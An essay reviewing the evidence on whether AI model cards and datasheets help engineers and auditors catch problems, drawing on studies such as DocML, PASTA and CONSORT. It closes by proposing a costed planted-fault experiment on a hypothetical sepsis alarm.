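An accurate card makes a system safer only if someone who writes or reads it notices a problem they would otherwise have missed. In a 2024 review of 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies, Winecoff and Bogen concluded that direct evidence linking documents to better governance was "limited". In an earlier version of the review, they described the support as "mixed".

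One reason is that hardly anyone had tested the formats on people. Of the 37 formats the review lists, 26 had been evaluated only by filling in an example, and another four had not been evaluated at all. In the empirical studies it lists, researchers observed practitioners in a lab in eleven, studied them at work in seven, and examined only published documents in three. The reviewers picked studies for their relevance and stopped when new ones added no new themes, so they may have missed some.

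### How documents are supposed to help

Winecoff and Bogen describe four ways in which documents could improve decisions:

- People who use a model or dataset later learn what it is fit for. A hospital might find out that an alarm's training data included no children.
- Teams inside a company have something to discuss. Many practitioners only glance at a document before asking its writers questions in a meeting.
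- Writing or reading about possible harms prompts people to think about them.
- Engineers who have to justify their choices may choose more carefully, and auditors can use the records to decide what to test.

The empirical studies also found four obstacles. Companies rarely reward documentation, so staff copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank. Readers may not understand the jargon, and can't easily ask the writers about it if another company built the model. Documentation tools are often separate from the software that engineers use all day. And staff who recognise a problem may have no power to fix it. At one company, practitioners discussed how to label people's race and recognised that identity was complicated, but the company still used a fixed list of mutually exclusive categories.

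### Engineers as readers and writers

The most encouraging evidence is for datasheets. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data for face recognition, and gave some of them a datasheet. Those engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than the others, and relied heavily on the datasheet to understand each issue.

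However, Winecoff and Bogen point out that engineers without a datasheet often recognised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them. Engineers in both groups struggled to develop a concrete plan. Part of the datasheet's benefit may therefore have come from reminding people to think about ethics, which a much shorter document could do. Counting the issues engineers raised also doesn't show how many were real problems.

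Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, came closer to measuring whether people find faults, because they planted errors. They built an add-on called DocML for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, links each section to the code it describes, explains what belongs in each section, and warns the user about empty ones.

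The researchers randomly divided 16 data scientists into two groups of eight, one with the add-on and one without. Everyone had heard about model cards beforehand. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places: the software library, the model's settings and the description of the data. The researchers didn't mention the contradictions. Participants spent about 20 minutes choosing a model and improving its card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the documentation.

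| Result | With the add-on | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who added anything about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted contradictions that participants fixed | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Participants who left the notebook's notes and the card inconsistent in the first task | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The prompts may have led people to write about ethics, but the evidence is weak. If the add-on had no effect, all three people who wrote about ethics would still end up in the group that used it one time in ten. With groups this small, the difference would have reached the usual 5% significance level only if at least five people in one group had written about ethics and nobody in the other had.

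A technical problem also kept one member of the add-on group from opening the add-on until the end of the second task. That person was one of the three who wrote about ethics, and the only one in the group to fix two contradictions. If that person is counted as a participant without the add-on, 2 of 7 participants with the add-on wrote about ethics, compared with 1 of 9 without it. Participants with the add-on then fixed 7 of 21 contradictions (33%), compared with 12 of 27 (44%) for those without it.

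The add-on did not help people find the planted errors, even though nearly everyone who had it used the links between the card and the code. People without it spent a lot of time scrolling through the notebook to find the right code, but they fixed about as many errors. The prompts probably changed what participants focused on. Participants without the add-on wrote mostly about the model's performance, while those with it spent more of their limited time reading about fairness and context. An auditor might see the same trade-off with any checklist, because working through the listed questions leaves less time for others.

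Longer forms do not necessarily make writers think about harm. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues) describes a study in which 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered every datasheet question about a dataset they had recently worked with. The questions cover consent, confidential data and demographic groups, but the participants did not connect them with responsible AI. They cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset than about what might go wrong if they used it. When they didn't know an answer, they typically didn't ask anyone.

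Heger and colleagues caution that their study did not evaluate datasheets. They gave participants all the questions in one Word document, whereas Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and answering them as the work proceeds. But a company facing a legal deadline could easily hand its staff a similar document, and they could complete it without considering whether anyone might get hurt.

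Twelve practitioners who documented their own AI systems in Yang and colleagues' *PASTA* study were more positive. They took an average of 28 minutes to fill in a model card, and one said that doing so "made me go back through my code and documentation". These are the practitioners' own impressions, and there was no comparison group.

Readers without technical training can struggle to understand the documentation. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 experts and then 20 analysts who use machine-learning models at work but have no formal training in them. The researchers designed a standard card and an interactive one for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. The interactive card lets readers enter their own sentences and examine results for different groups of data. The researchers concluded that interactivity helps such readers,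 but only with careful design and guidance. One expert said that people without training don't know which questions to ask. Winecoff and Bogen report that a significant proportion of the non-technical participants couldn't identify the model's basic purpose.

An interactive model card lets people test the model as well as read about it. If a nurse enters an invented patient's readings into the hypothetical sepsis alarm and gets no warning, the nurse learns something from the alarm's output, not from its documentation. If people understand a model better after using an interactive card, researchers would need to separate the effect of testing the model from the effect of reading about it before crediting the written part.

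### Auditors and other outsiders

Engineers usually know a system well or can ask a colleague. Outsiders depend more on the documents, and some doubt that the documents are much use. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 13 people from civil society organisations and six lawyers and legal researchers in 2023. Each participant chose a type of document, such as a model card or datasheet, and commented aloud on a completed example from a technology company.

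The participants valued documentation in principle, but they had four main complaints:

- The documents serve the companies' needs before those of the people whom the AI affects. A participant who was reading about accuracy objected that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better".
- Companies may publish documents for their best models and keep quiet about the ones that most need scrutiny.
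- Disclosing a problem doesn't fix it, and may even make it seem acceptable. One lawyer thought the limitations listed for a tool that detects emotion in text were so serious that a statement of them was not enough.
- Some documents shift responsibility to users by telling them to make good choices.

Participants wanted to know who had framed the problem the system was meant to solve, what incentives the developers had and how much the data labellers earned. They also recognised that a company's lawyers would discourage it from admitting known risks.

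These are opinions, and the researchers did not count how many problems participants found in the examples. Some people refused invitations to take part because the researchers worked for a technology company, so Kawakami and colleagues suspect that their participants were friendlier to industry than average.

Selective publication could also bias research on documentation. If companies mostly document their better models, documented models will have fewer accidents even if nobody reads the documents. A simple comparison of documented and undocumented systems would then overstate the benefit of documentation. Tracking hospitals before and after the repeal of the US model-card rule would reduce this bias, but other things will change at the same time.

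Documents have a definite job in the internal audit method that Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It is meant for a company's own auditors and has five main stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review the intended use and assess whom the system could harm.
2. Mapping: they find out who built it and who has a stake in it, partly by interviewing staff.
3. Collecting documents: they use a checklist to gather the development records, including model cards and datasheets.
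4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and write a plan for reducing the risks.

For the sepsis alarm, a datasheet collected in the third stage might show that the alarm relies on pulse oximeters. Skin colour can distort those readings, so the auditors would know to compare the alarm's performance across skin colours in the fourth stage. Without the datasheet, they would have to think of that test themselves. Documents could plausibly help auditors in this way, but Raji and colleagues illustrated the idea with invented cases and didn't measure how many faults auditors found.

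*PASTA* automates the document review in an audit. Yang and colleagues have a language model compare sections of a model card with the articles of five laws and bills, including the EU AI Act. The model scores each pair from 0 (no violation) to 5 (clear violation). Checking one card against all five takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

To evaluate *PASTA*'s violation scores, the researchers hired three lawyers to judge 324 pairs from three cards. The lawyers took nearly nine hours each on average, and they agreed only moderately. The rank correlation between *PASTA*'s scores and the lawyers' median scores was 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relationship. *PASTA*'s scores were within one point of the lawyers' on 94% of the pairs.

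The 94% is weaker evidence than it appears because many of the pairs involved little or no violation. A program that always answered 0 would also come within one point on any pair that the lawyers scored 0 or 1. *PASTA* tended to score severe violations too low, and those are the ones an auditor most needs to catch. The choice of pairs also favoured the tool, because Yang and colleagues used the six types of section to which *PASTA* itself had given the highest average violation scores. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about problems in sections that it had rated as harmless.

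A document checker also can't verify that the document is true. One of the twelve practitioners said that if *PASTA* flagged something, they might delete it from the documentation. For example, the maker of the sepsis alarm could delete the sentence "we did not test this on children" and perhaps get a better score without changing the alarm. An auditor who relied on the tool would then be worse off than one who had read the original card.

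Still, *PASTA* seems to help developers learn what the law requires. Half of the practitioners discovered obligations they had not considered, and five of the seven who said they were familiar with AI policy had overlooked major ones.

### What happened with reports of clinical trials

Medicine has used documentation standards for much longer. The CONSORT guidelines, first published in 1996, list what a report of a randomised clinical trial should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of the guidelines, covering more than 16,000 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, although the difference was statistically significant for only five.

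This is reasonable evidence that standards produce fuller documents, although journals with careful editors may be more likely to endorse CONSORT in the first place. It is weaker evidence that readers make better decisions, because a full report helps a patient only if a doctor reads it, notices what matters and chooses a different treatment as a result.

Readers can miss most of the errors in a document even when they have the full text. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, and short training courses made little difference.

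### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers could test AI documentation in a similar way. They would build a realistic sepsis alarm, plant faults in it, and randomly assign auditors either a thin file, such as a two-page model card, or a full one, such as all the documentation that Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires. Both groups would get the same access to the running alarm, the same patient records for testing, and two days to find the faults.

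Most of the faults should be ones that an auditor could also detect by testing the alarm. If auditors could find the faults only by reading the full file, the group given the file would be bound to do better, and the experiment would prove nothing.

| Planted fault | What the full file contains | How an auditor could detect it without the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients are in both the training and the test data | Lists of patients in each set | Test the alarm on new patients and get a lower catch rate, though not the reason |
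| The alarm misses many maternity cases | Results for each ward | Test maternity patients separately |
| The ward runs an older version than the one in the test report | Version numbers for the test and the release | Repeat the test and get different results |
| The company never tested the alarm on children | A false statement that it did | Test children's records |
| The paging software loses one warning in ten | Nothing | Count the warnings that reach the nurses |

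The last two rows test whether a full file can do harm. Auditors might believe the false statement, or spend so long reading that they never test the pager. Some auditors should also get an alarm with no planted faults, because a full file might lead people to report more problems, including imaginary ones.

Suppose that 40% of auditors with the thin file find a particular fault. That is about the rate in Bhat and colleagues' study, where participants fixed 19 of the 48 planted contradictions. If the full file raises the share to 60%, the number of auditors needed in each group is

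*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97.

The 0.5 is the average of the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment needs 194 auditors in total. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 40% to 50%, would take about 388 auditors in each group.

Planting several faults would reduce these numbers, since each auditor would provide several results. The saving is less than it first appears because a good auditor will tend to find most of the faults and a poor one will miss most of them. With five faults and a correlation of 0.2 between one auditor's results, each group would need about

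97 × (1 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 5 ≈ 35 auditors.

Finding even 70 qualified people would be difficult. Few auditors know both machine learning and medical devices, and students would be a poor substitute because they might need the full file much more than professionals do. If each auditor worked 16 hours at $50 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues paid their lawyers, fees would total $56,000 for 70 people or about $155,000 for 194. Experienced assessors would probably charge more.

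Researchers would also struggle to get a real file, because companies are unlikely to lend them a confidential one, particularly for an experiment that involves adding mistakes to it. They would have to write hundreds of consistent pages themselves, and any accidental inconsistency would become an extra fault. They could run the alarm only on old or simulated records, because nobody should plant faults in a device that treats patients.

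Scoring the results takes judgement too. If an auditor writes "performance on some wards may be lower than expected", someone has to decide whether that counts as finding the maternity problem. The scorers shouldn't know which file the auditor had, and the researchers should publish the scoring rules before the experiment starts. Auditors who know they are in an experiment will also search harder than in a routine audit, which could make the files look more or less useful than they normally are.

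Researchers could run a cheap pilot with AI auditors by giving hundreds of copies of a language model either the thin or the full file, then discarding faults that were too easy or impossible to find. The results would not show how human auditors behave, but they would be useful in themselves if auditors come to rely on tools like *PASTA*.

The European notified bodies are a promising source of participants for the main experiment. Their assessors have to learn the AI Act's requirements before the rules for medical devices apply in August 2028, so an exercise with planted faults could serve as both training and a randomised trial. The bodies would have to agree in advance to publish the results, including how many assessors missed each fault, and some might not want their customers to see those numbers.
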